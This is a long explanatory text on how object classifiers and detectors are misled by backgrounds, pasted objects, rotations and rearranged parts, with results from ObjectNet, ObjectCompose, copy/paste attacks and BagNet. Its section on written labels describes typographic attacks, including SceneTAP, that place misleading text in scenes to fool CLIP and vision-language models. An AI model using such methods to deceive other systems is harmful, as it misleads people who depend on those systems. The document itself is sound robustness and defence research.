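ImageNet-9, the nine-class test by Xiao and colleagues, isolates the effect of background more cleanly. Its "background gap" is the accuracy a model loses when an object is pasted onto a background from a random class instead of one from its own class. For ResNet-50, the gap was 6.0 points, as calculated earlier. It would probably be larger with all 1,000 ImageNet labels, because the nine classes are so broad that mistaking one breed of dog for another doesn't count as an error.

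For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid nearly 6,000 crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes, instead of cutting and pasting objects into existing pictures. A phone app specified which of four rooms to use, which of 50 rotations to give the object, and whether to hold the camera above it, beside it or at 45°. The app showed the rotation by drawing a tilted block over the camera picture, and workers matched it to within about 20°. The researchers discarded roughly half of the submissions, leaving 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

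Six classifiers released between 2012 and 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on those 113 classes than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people got about 95% right.

The app assigned rotation, viewpoint and room at random and recorded them, so their effects can be separated. Barbu and colleagues report that the best and worst settings differ by 20 points for rotation, 15 for viewpoint and 15 for background. The effects of other differences from ImageNet, such as clutter, lighting, phone camera quality and the particular mug or chair a worker owned, can't be separated this way. "Background" here means only the type of room, since workers decided where in the room to put the object.

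Even the 15-point gap for background may be mostly chance. The researchers ranked the four rooms from best to worst separately for each class, then averaged the results by rank. This produces a gap even if rooms make no difference, because each room's score varies by chance and the ranking always puts the highest score first. Each class has about 41 photographs per room. For a class with 29% accuracy, chance alone gives each room's score a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the best of four rooms would beat the worst by about 14 points on average. This expected gap is somewhat smaller for very easy or very hard classes. ObjectNet is therefore good evidence that these classifiers did badly on ordinary household photographs, but weak evidence that the choice of room was the cause.

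Clutter accounts for part of the drop. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew a box around the target in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and ran classifiers on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original report, which recovers about a quarter to a third of the drop. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% on whole images to 70.3% on boxes. Cropping also makes the object larger, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of clutter alone. Accuracy was still far below that on ImageNet, and Borji found that many ObjectNet images are hard for people too.

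Training on a few ObjectNet images closed only part of the gap. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet images per class, which raised accuracy on other ObjectNet images from 29% to 39%. With 64 images per class, accuracy reached 50%. In an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. If the classifier had only needed to adapt to a new style of photograph, a few examples should have helped more.

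### People in the wrong scene

A person who glimpses a brown shape by the sea might also mistake it for a boat. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, tested this with 2,259 pictures of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. Participants saw a box marking where the object would appear, viewed the picture for 200 milliseconds, and named the object in one typed word. The objects ranged from about 1° of visual angle, the width of a little finger at arm's length, to about 8°.

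Context helped people most when the object was small. People identified the smallest objects correctly about five times as often when they saw the whole picture as when they saw only the object in its box. For the largest objects, the ratio was only about 1.1. The odds example predicts this, since a large object supplies plenty of evidence by itself.

The context helped because its content was recognisable. Moderately blurring the surroundings did not reduce the benefit, and neither did cutting the picture into quarters and rearranging them, as long as the quarter with the object stayed in place. Cutting it into 16 pieces reduced the benefit, and replacing the surroundings with a texture that had similar fine-scale statistics but no recognisable content eliminated it. Seeing the scene for 25 milliseconds before the object appeared was enough to improve accuracy.

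Zhang and colleagues then pasted each object into another picture, from either the same class or a different one. People, too, did worse in mismatched scenes than when they saw the object alone. They gave roughly 40% fewer correct answers at the three smaller sizes and 24% fewer at the largest. In percentage points, though, the drop was smallest for the tiniest objects, because people could hardly name those even without a misleading scene.

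Pasting leaves odd edges and lighting, so Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, built scenes in a 3D simulation of furnished apartments. This let them break one regularity at a time:

- gravity, by lifting an object 25 centimetres so that it floats
- co-occurrence, by putting it somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom
- relative size, by enlarging it two, three or four times
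- gravity and co-occurrence together, for example by fixing it halfway up a wall in the wrong room

They also made ordinary versions and versions with plain grey or noise around the object. In all, they produced 15,773 images of 36 kinds of object and showed people a selection of them for 200 milliseconds each.

Each violation lowered people's accuracy, especially for small objects. Breaking gravity and co-occurrence together lowered it the most, and for small objects it made accuracy much worse than having no context at all. Enlarging an object without changing its surroundings also made people less accurate, even though larger objects are normally easier to name.

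These experiments show that misleading context is a problem for people as well as machines. However, people saw each mismatched scene for only a fifth of a second. The results for rotated objects showed that people who struggle after a brief glimpse can be almost perfect with unlimited time, while an ordinary classifier gains nothing from extra time.

### A model with separate inputs for object and scene

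Bomatter and colleagues also designed a model, CRTNet, to use context without depending on it. Its input is a picture with a box around the target. One network processes an enlarged crop of the box, and another processes the whole picture and produces a description of each of 49 regions. An attention mechanism then combines the object's description with those of the regions, giving more weight to the most useful regions. This produces one set of label probabilities, $y_{t,c}$, based on both target and context.

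A separate classifier produces a second set, $y_t$, from the crop alone. Another component looks at the crop and estimates how far to trust that second set, as a number $p$ between 0 and 1. The final answer is a weighted average:

$$y=p\,y_t+(1-p)\,y_{t,c}$$

For a cow on a beach, suppose the crop alone gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and the version with context gives it 0.1. If $p$ is 0.8, the final probability is 0.74 and the answer is "cow". If the animal is a distant blur and $p$ is 0.3, the final probability is 0.34 and the scene determines the answer. This design follows the reasoning of the odds example that clear objects should override their surroundings.

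The researchers ran CRTNet and DenseNet, a classifier that received only the crop, on the pasted pictures from Zhang and colleagues. The table shows percent accuracy for the smallest objects (0.5° to 1°) and the largest (7° to 9°).

| | Original picture | Matching scene | Mismatched scene | Object alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, smallest objects | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| CRTNet, smallest | 50.2 | 43.9 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
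| DenseNet, smallest | 13.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| People, largest objects | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
| CRTNet, largest | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
| DenseNet, largest | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 74.9 |

CRTNet used context very effectively in the original pictures, especially for small objects, but its weighting mechanism did not stop misleading scenes from lowering its accuracy. On the largest objects, its accuracy was 16.6 points lower in a mismatched scene than for the object alone, close to the 18.4 points that people lost. In mismatched scenes, it was only 3 points more accurate than DenseNet on the largest objects and about level with it on the smallest. It scored higher than people in these scenes, but it chose from 55 labels while people could type any word.

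DenseNet lost 11.4 points on the largest objects even though its input was cropped to exclude the wider scene. The crops still contained the pasted edges and some new background in the corners. DenseNet lost 7.7 points when objects were pasted into a matching scene, so most of the loss came from the pasting itself.

In the simulated apartments, Bomatter and colleagues found that CRTNet's accuracy across 12 conditions correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.66 for DenseNet. But a version of CRTNet that answered from the target alone also reached 0.89, so the correlation isn't evidence that the model uses context as people do.

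### Repainted backgrounds

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to replace a picture's background without cutting anything out. One model outlines the object, and a second writes a caption for the original picture. The image generator, Stable Diffusion, then repaints everything outside the outline according to a text prompt. This should leave the object unchanged.

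The ordinary prompts were the class name, the original picture's caption, a background colour or a texture. For a harder test, the researchers optimised the background against a classifier, ResNet-50. They adjusted the generator's internal image representation $z$ and its encoding of the prompt $e$ over 30 rounds to make the classifier's loss on the true label $y$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{z,\,e}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(I_{z,e}),\,y\big)$$

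Here $F$ is the classifier and $I_{z,e}$ is the repainted picture. The search changes only the background, so the result is an adversarial example whose pixel changes need not be small.

The researchers tested seven ImageNet classifiers, seven CLIP models and seven models of EVA-CLIP, a later version of CLIP whose training is more stable on very large datasets. The table shows average accuracy in percent on 1,000 images. For colours and textures, it shows accuracy on the prompt where models did worst.

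| Background | ImageNet classifiers | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7 | 77.4 | 91.7 |
| Repainted from class name | 94.7 | 81.6 | 91.7 |
| Repainted from caption | 91.1 | 71.5 | 84.0 |
| Colour | 83.4 | 59.1 | 80.6 |
| Texture | 81.6 | 58.9 | 80.1 |
| Optimised against ResNet-50 | 21.7 | 32.9 | 64.2 |

Backgrounds generated from ordinary prompts lowered the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy by between 3 and 16 points, and optimised backgrounds lowered it by 76 points. The backgrounds were optimised against ResNet-50 only, and its accuracy fell to 2.0%. The other six classifiers also fell, to between 14% and 32%, so the images exploited weaknesses that the models share.

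Optimised backgrounds show how badly a model can do when someone searches for a background that makes it fail. They don't show how often this happens by chance, and some may not look like any real place, since nothing in the objective keeps them plausible. Ordinary prompts give a better idea of everyday variation, but none of them describes a wrong scene. The caption prompt describes the original scene, yet the ImageNet classifiers still scored 6.6 points lower with it. Part of that drop may be because the researchers chose pictures that these same seven classifiers had tended to get right, so almost any change would lower the score. Neither test therefore measures how well models recognise an object in a realistic but unexpected scene, such as a cow on a beach.

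Preserving the object is very important in such tests. LANCE, an earlier method that edits pictures through text prompts, lowered the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy by 12.3 points. When Malik and colleagues covered the backgrounds of both the LANCE pictures and the originals, accuracy was still much lower on the LANCE pictures. The edits had altered the objects, so the drop was weak evidence about the effect of context.

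Malik and colleagues conclude that object detectors are more resilient than classifiers. One detector's average precision fell from 58.0 to 47.4 on backgrounds repainted from the caption and to 37.1 on optimised ones. The comparison with classifiers is weak because detectors are scored on average precision and classifiers on accuracy, which are different scales, and because the researchers had optimised the backgrounds in a related detection dataset to fool a classifier.

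### Newer models and CLIP

The repainted pictures give little evidence that CLIP-type models depend less on background than ImageNet classifiers do, even though their training captions describe objects in many more settings than ImageNet contains. Textured backgrounds lowered CLIP's accuracy by 18.6 points, slightly more than they lowered the ImageNet classifiers' accuracy. Repainting from the class name raised CLIP's accuracy by 4 points. Malik and colleagues suggest that this is because the image generator encodes prompts with CLIP's own text encoder. If so, CLIP was using cues in the new backgrounds that it associates with the class.

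EVA-CLIP did better, losing 11.6 points on textures and about 28 on optimised backgrounds, where the older CLIP models lost about 45. Several EVA-CLIP models are also much larger than the CLIP models, so the improvement may be due to size as well as training method.

Bersch and colleagues put objects into scenes that really don't suit them, and they varied the degree of mismatch. Their measure of mismatch comes from the classifiers themselves. In the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, each label has a list of weights, $u_i$, and labels for similar-looking things have similar lists. The distance between labels $i$ and $j$ is

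$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. Then they erased the original objects from 1,137 photographs and inserted others whose labels ranged from very close to very distant.

The 9-to-19-point fall reported earlier was gradual and appeared in all 35 models, including CLIP. It remained after the researchers allowed for the object's size and position, which background was used and, in a separate sample, the visibility of the pasted edges. So training on captions has not removed CLIP's dependence on background. When the object was missing altogether, BEiT and ConvNeXt, two newer families of image models, still had the correct label among their five best guesses up to about 40% of the time. CLIP did so less often, so in this respect it depended less on the background.

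The gradual decline depends on how one defines distance. The curves had different shapes when the distances came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, or from CLIP's text encoder. Nobody has yet checked whether the classifiers' distances match what people would find out of place. With some backgrounds, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. This happened more often with scenes of human surroundings, while nature scenes mostly caused the expected interference, possibly because they look more alike and so create stronger expectations.

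Bersch and colleagues also examined where the errors arise inside a vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into patches and gathers information from them into a summary, which determines the label. They applied the label layer to each patch separately to see which patches supported the label of the inserted object. In some errors, many patches supported the right label but the summary produced another. The right label was still among the top five in 98.7% of these cases.

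The researchers wrote a rule that sometimes replaces the top label with the runner-up, depending on how close their scores are and how tightly the supporting patches cluster. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors, changed 456 correct answers to wrong ones, and raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points. They chose its settings on the same images, so the gain on new images could be smaller. Most of the accuracy lost at greater distances came from another kind of error, in which few patches indicated the object at all.

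## Pasting objects into a picture

Pasting an elephant into a picture of a living room can cause an object detector to make mistakes about the elephant, the furniture, or both.

### Sliding an object across a scene

Rosenfeld and colleagues used photographs from COCO, which come with masks recording which pixels belong to each object. Their program chose two photographs at random, copied an object from one and pasted it onto the other, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. It then moved the object across and down the picture in steps of 10 pixels, making a test image at each position where the whole object fitted in the frame. A typical pair of photographs gave about a thousand test images. The researchers left out objects that were too large to move far or too small to recognise without their surroundings. They ran five detectors on both the test images and the original photographs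 and compared the results.

The living room example comes from the strongest of the five detectors, a version of the widely used Faster R-CNN. It missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it "chair" at one. Its detections of other objects changed too, including some objects that the elephant didn't touch. Depending on the elephant's position, it stopped detecting a cup or some books, or changed a chair's label to "couch".

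The researchers chose the elephant and the living room themselves. They made their other examples from random pairs but ranked the results by how many new kinds of object the detector reported, so the published pictures over-represent the scenes where detection was most disrupted. In one of these, they pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs. The detector found the keyboard but labelled a partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard in another position, it labelled a hot dog as a teddy bear.

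An elephant among books is an unlikely combination, so the researchers also copied objects to new positions within the same photograph. Errors still occurred. A cow's foot near a television was labelled a "remote", and the base of a plant near someone's hand was labelled a handbag or a cup. Unfamiliar combinations therefore can't be the only cause of the errors.

### Counting the disturbed positions

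To measure how often the original objects are affected, Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated a matching score. Let $D_0$ be the set of boxes that the detector reports for the untouched photograph, and $D_T$ the set it reports after pasting. The program pairs boxes from the two sets, allowing only pairs with the same label, and chooses the pairing $M$ with the greatest total overlap. The score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_{(a,b)\in M}\mathrm{IoU}(a,b)}{\max\big(|D_T|-1,\ |D_0|\big)}$$

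The 1 in the denominator accounts for the pasted object's own box. If every original box remains unchanged and the only new box is the elephant's, the score is 1.

Suppose the detector originally finds a chair, a couch, a television and a cup. After the elephant is pasted in, it finds the elephant, the couch, the television and a second "couch" where the chair is. The couch matches its old box with an IoU of 0.9, and the television matches its old box with an IoU of 1.0. The relabelled chair and the missing cup have no match, so the score is 1.9 / max(3, 4), or about 0.48. If labels didn't have to match, the chair's box might match its old one with an IoU of 0.95, and the score would be 2.85 / 4, or about 0.71.

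The researchers calculated scores for 29 images, this time moving the object in steps of 5 pixels. They counted a position as disturbed if its score fell below a threshold. The table shows the percentage of disturbed positions.

| Positions counted | Threshold 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All, ignoring labels | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
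| Pasted object covers no original box | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9.0 | 22.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object disturbed the original detections at 20.6% of positions, but at only 4.5% when it covered none of them. Most of the disturbance at this threshold therefore comes from the pasted object covering other objects, which unsurprisingly makes them harder to detect.

The 0.5 threshold is lenient, since a detector that loses one object out of four can still score 0.75. In any picture with fewer than 20 detections, a single lost or relabelled object brings the score below 0.95, but small shifts in the boxes can also do this. The 9% in the 0.95 column is therefore a rough upper limit on how often an uncovered object vanished or changed its label. (The table's caption defines the threshold differently, as the minimum overlap for two boxes to match. Under that definition, one lost object counts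 at any threshold, and the limit is lower.) These averages are also uncertain, because neighbouring positions give almost the same picture and there were only 29 images.

In the table, detections of objects far from the elephant sometimes change, but only at a small minority of positions. This is a milder effect than Quanta Magazine described when it reported that the elephant's mere presence caused the system to "forget itself". The detectors in this study also processed each image separately, so an object that had left the picture could have no effect. The article's concern that a car might miss a pedestrian because it had passed a turkey a second earlier therefore doesn't apply to them.

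The score also deliberately excludes the pasted object, so the study gives no rate for how often detectors missed or mislabelled the elephant. Its evidence for those errors is a set of examples.

### Why other objects change

Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, is the simplest cause. It is also the most common, judging by the table. But Rosenfeld and colleagues found the detectors quite robust to it in many of their examples, and occlusion can't directly explain changes to objects that the elephant doesn't cover.

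The errors may also come from the detector responding to the abrupt edges left when an object is cut out. Copying an object within one photograph doesn't remove this problem, because the copy has the same abrupt edges. The researchers did not try blending the edges, so the study doesn't show how many of the errors would occur with an elephant that was really in the scene.

Rosenfeld and colleagues put most weight on what they call feature interference, in which pixels around an object, inside or outside its box, affect its label. They demonstrated this with a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 had labelled "zebra":

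1. They blacked out everything outside the cat's box. The label was still "zebra".
2. They also blacked out everything inside the box that wasn't cat. The label changed to "cat".
3. They kept only the cat's pixels inside the box and filled the area outside it with random noise. The label changed to "dog".

Blacking out the rest of the box corrected the label, so pixels near the cat but not part of it had caused the error. The noise result shows that pixels beyond the box matter too. The demonstration is clear, but it involves one cat, and neither the black surroundings nor the noise resembles anything in a normal photograph. The researchers think interference is perhaps the root cause of most of the errors, which goes well beyond what this test shows. They suggest that a feedback pass focused on one object, rather like a person's second look, would reduce the interference.

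Non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping boxes, could spread an error to objects some distance from the elephant. Suppose a "chair" box has been suppressing a weaker "couch" box that overlaps it. If the elephant hides part of the chair and the "chair" box disappears, the "couch" box survives and may suppress another box on its far side, and so on. The researchers suggest this but did not test it. Because such a chain starts with the elephant hiding something, it's a poor explanation for the 4.5% of cases in which the elephant covered none of the original detections.

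The elephant's own label may depend on its position for a simpler reason. Networks of this type repeatedly shrink the image as they process it, so shifting an object by a few pixels can change the output considerably.

The detectors in the study date from 2018 or earlier. DETR, a transformer-based detector introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), predicts all its boxes at once. *Transformers in Vision* (2021), a survey, notes that DETR needs no non-maximum suppression, so the chain of deletions cannot occur. But a distant elephant could still interfere with the detection of the cup, because DETR combines information from the entire image. Its designers think this is probably also why it does well on large objects.

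Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, found that DETR performed well when parts of the image were hidden but did worse than YOLOv5, a non-transformer detector, on corrupted images. If occlusion causes most of the disturbance, the first result suggests that DETR would have fewer disturbed positions. But they did not paste objects into images, so their results don't show how often DETR changes its labels for objects that the pasted object doesn't cover.

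### Choosing a piece that produces a particular error

Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted objects at random and recorded what went wrong. Other researchers have looked for pieces of natural images that push a classifier towards a particular wrong label. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) calls this a copy/paste attack. Researchers usually do this to learn what a network responds to. A correct explanation of the network should predict which pieces will fool it.

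In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found such pieces by mapping the internal activity of InceptionV1, the classifier that won the 2014 ImageNet competition. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded how strongly its neurons responded at one random spot in each. They arranged these records on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid and averaged the records in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce roughly the same response. The resulting map lets people see what the network distinguishes.

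To compare two similar classes, grey whale and great white shark, the researchers arranged the cells by which class they favoured. One cell on the shark side seemed to respond to white teeth and a pink mouth, and also to the red stitching on a baseball. So they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label became "great white shark". With a larger ball, it became "baseball".

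A comparison of frying pans and woks showed noodles on the wok side. Unlike the baseball, this cue comes from a real association, since woks contain noodles more often than frying pans do, at least in photographs. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that adding noodles to the corner of a frying pan picture caused the network to misclassify it 45% of the time, while some other patches worked up to 93% of the time.

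Carter and colleagues tested ten patches, each on 1,000 images from the relevant class. The patches produced the intended wrong label in about two in five images, or about one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also pasted in random noise to check that the patches weren't working just by hiding the original object. They had used the map to pick the patches, and they caution that many pairs of classes yield no such patches.

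Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described in words what individual neurons respond to in a ResNet-18 network that classifies scenes. They marked where in each picture a neuron responded most strongly, then used a program to find a combination of labelled concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that covered the same areas. One neuron that supported the label "swimming hole" matched "water or river, and not blue". When the researchers coloured the water blue, the label changed to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks. Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room". The other networks did not make this error, so it probably reflects a quirk of one network rather than a pattern in the training photographs.

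These examples show that the descriptions can predict errors, but Mu and Andreas made the examples by hand and give no overall success rate. The descriptions also matched the areas where the neurons responded only loosely. Even the longest, with up to ten concepts, had an average IoU of 0.099.

### Automating the search

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. To find pieces that make one class (the source) look like another (the target), their program works as follows:

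1. Use an image generator to create artificial patches that push any source image towards the target label, wherever they appear in it.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural images through the classifier, recording the activity in the layer just before the labels.
3. Keep the 300 natural images whose activity is most similar to that of an artificial patch, skipping any for which the target is among the classifier's ten best guesses.
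4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions in 50 source images, and keep the ten that raise the target's score the most.

The artificial patches work well but are hard to interpret, whereas a person can describe the natural images that replace them. The program reproduced all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of. It also found that pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope makes the network label it a "carton", and that pasting in a black-and-white bird makes the network more likely to answer "killer whale". Casper and colleagues attribute the cat error to bias in the training photographs, and the bird error to the network treating different things as equivalent.

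The researchers ran the search with each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the source and the five classes that the network most often confused with it as targets. This gave 50,000 patches, each covering about 15% of the picture. A patch's success rate was the share of source images that the network gave the target label with the patch, minus the share it gave that label without the patch. Only 6.9% of all patches had a success rate of at least 50%, compared with 19.5% of the best patches for each pair of classes.

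As a control, the researchers cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of these reached 50%. So pasting in part of the target worked more often than pasting in the natural pieces the search had found. The search is still useful because its pieces mostly show something other than the target, and so reveal unexpected associations. Some pieces, however, showed something close to the target. For example, patches that caused hippopotamuses to be classified as Indian elephants showed African elephants.

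Unrelated classes were much harder to confuse. When Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, just one of 1,000 natural patches had a success rate of at least 50%. About half of the patches fooled the classifier at least once, but each was tested on 50 images. Natural objects that reliably make a classifier mistake one thing for something completely different seem to be rare, at least for this network.

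All of these attacks targeted networks whose designs are now about a decade old. InceptionV1 and ResNet-18 are also much smaller than current classifiers, so the success rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to newer models.

### Written labels

A pasted word can mislead models trained on captioned images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits this discovery to Goh and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that CLIP could classify an object with a handwritten label as whatever was written on the label. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Captions often repeat words visible in a picture, such as the name on a shop front, which probably explains why CLIP represents a picture of a word similarly to the word itself.

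Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. For the control images, they covered the word with the note's own colour and left everything else unchanged. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would score 50%. The writing lowered the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type models by an average of 26 percentage points.

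The table shows percent accuracy for two models of that type and six that generate text.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
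| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

OpenAI's CLIP chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. The LLaVA models use the same CLIP network as their image encoder, yet the larger one named the object in 84.9% of cases. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify the object, and the larger language model makes better use of it. But size doesn't help consistently. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA did no better than the 7-billion one, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 52.0%, while the 4-billion version scored 58.1%.

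*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) gives further evidence that CLIP represents both the object and the word. CLIP almost stopped making the error when the candidate descriptions mentioned the writing, as in "an image of a stingray with the word 'tape player' written on it". When the only options are "stingray" and "tape player", both describe something in the picture, so the test partly measures which one a model treats as the subject. But GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually chose the object when given the same two options.

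Training data also affects accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues compared copies of one CLIP-type network trained on ten different datasets, and accuracy with the writing visible ranged from 68% to 92%.

Systems built on CLIP also have this weakness. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) found it in classifiers that other researchers had adapted from CLIP for different tasks. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, report that written words still interfere with the image encoders of several recent VLMs. They traced the problem to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how information moves between patches of an image. They found these heads by measuring which patches contributed most to each head's output and selecting the heads that drew mainly on patches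 with writing. Switching those heads off substantially improved the VLMs' answers about pictures with misleading text, without retraining. *Dyslexify* (2025) had already used a similar approach on CLIP itself.

The chat models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o, the best of them, lost only 2.7 points to the handwritten notes, so this test leaves little room to measure improvement. *Not What You Asked For* describes a harder attack called SceneTAP, in which a language model plans wording that suits the scene and places it where it is most likely to mislead. SceneTAP fooled leading VLMs of its time even when the text was physically placed in real surroundings.

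## Rearranging the parts of an object

Unusual poses and scenes can make a classifier change its answer when it shouldn't, as when it misses an overturned bus or a cow on a beach. Rearranging parts usually causes the opposite failure, in which the classifier gives the same answer even though the object's structure has been destroyed. An ordinary accuracy score can count this as a success, as with the shuffled school bus, so researchers either compare the model with people on the same pictures or build pictures in which moving the pieces changes the right answer.

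### A classifier that ignores arrangement

In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNet, a classifier that can't use the arrangement of an object's parts. The name refers to the "bag of words" method, which classifies a text by counting its words and ignoring their order. BagNet treats an image in a similar way:

1. It takes small, overlapping square patches from all over the image.
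2. It gives each patch a score for every label, using only the pixels inside that patch.
3. It averages the scores over all the patches and picks the label with the highest average.

If $s_k(p_i)$ is the score that patch $p_i$ gives to label $k$, the image's score for that label is

$$z_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_k(p_i)$$

An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A bus and a heap of the same patches therefore get the same scores and the same label. (Shuffling a real photograph does change the scores a little, because some patches straddle the cuts.)

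Doshi and colleagues report the ImageNet accuracy of three BagNets: 41.4% with patches 9 pixels wide, 55.1% with 17-pixel patches and 61.3% with 33-pixel patches. Classifiers usually receive ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, so even the largest patch covers only about 2% of the picture. An ordinary vision transformer in the same study scored 76.4%, so the BagNet with the largest patches reached four-fifths of the transformer's accuracy without any information about how the parts fit together.

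A classifier can label most ImageNet photographs correctly from fur, feathers, wheel spokes and other small details. Learning how parts are arranged therefore reduces a network's training loss only modestly, and the network can come to rely on small details as a shortcut. But BagNet's accuracy doesn't show that other classifiers work the same way, because they can combine information from distant parts of an image. A separate test is needed to find out whether they do.

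### Texture against outline

Most early tests used convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, which slide small filters across an image and build up larger patterns layer by layer. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) proposed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that these networks rely more on surface texture than on an object's overall shape.

Researchers have used cue-conflict images to test whether people and neural networks recognise objects by shape or texture. In these images, a computer repaints one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's cracked grey skin. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) reports that people who saw hundreds of these pictures nearly always named the shape, while four classifiers tended to name the texture. Doshi and colleagues report that people typically give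 the shape answer about 95% of the time, while networks such as ResNet-50 give the texture answer about 70–80% of the time.

Networks can also use local cues other than texture. Baker and colleagues, whose scrambled objects reduced human accuracy to 28%, also gave networks silhouettes filled with the texture of other objects. Shape had some influence on the networks' labels for man-made objects but little or none on their labels for animals. The networks couldn't classify glass figurines or outline drawings at all, but they correctly classified some plain silhouettes, which have no surface texture.

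The researchers suspected that the networks were using short stretches of edge. To test this, they altered the fine detail of the contour but preserved the overall shape, the opposite of scrambling. People had no difficulty with these pictures, but the networks could no longer classify them accurately. Scrambling had made people fail without changing the networks' labels. Together, the two results are much stronger evidence than either alone, because they rule out the explanation that one kind of picture was harder for everyone.

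### Silhouettes with mismatched halves

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, used animal silhouettes to test how the arrangement of parts affects recognition. They showed each animal whole, fragmented, or as a "Frankenstein", their term for a silhouette cut along its horizontal midline and rejoined with the bottom half flipped from left to right. A Frankenstein bear, for example, has its front legs under its rump. The change preserves nearly all of the original contour, so a model that relies on local pieces of edge loses little of the information it uses.

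People did worse on the Frankensteins than on whole animals, but the networks' accuracy hardly changed. This steadiness is a problem because it means the networks weren't using the relation between the top and bottom of the animal. Baker and Elder also tested networks trained or designed to resemble the brain more closely, but these were also insensitive to arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues object that some Frankensteins may be identical to the original, because flipping does not change a symmetric shape such as a turtle seen from above. They also object that a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement that would be visible in an ordinary picture. The flip is a mild change too, since the animal's back stays above its legs. A network could be sensitive to that coarser arrangement and still fail to distinguish a Frankenstein from the original.

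Silhouettes are also an unusual input for a network trained on photographs. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) cites earlier work in which networks classified only about 40% of silhouettes correctly. If a network struggles with whole silhouettes, its response to rearranged ones may reveal little about how it handles photographs.

### One set of pieces, two animals

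The paired pictures of Doshi and colleagues, in which the same 16 squares form two different animals, avoid most of these problems. The researchers call them object anagrams and made them with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. For a wolf and an elephant, the procedure was as follows:

1. Pick a random rearrangement of a 4-by-4 grid of squares.
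2. Start with an image of pure noise.
3. Estimate what noise to remove so that the image looks more like a wolf.
4. Rearrange the squares and estimate what noise to remove so that the result looks more like an elephant.
5. Put the elephant estimate back into the original order, add it to the wolf estimate, and use the total to update the image.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the noise is gone.

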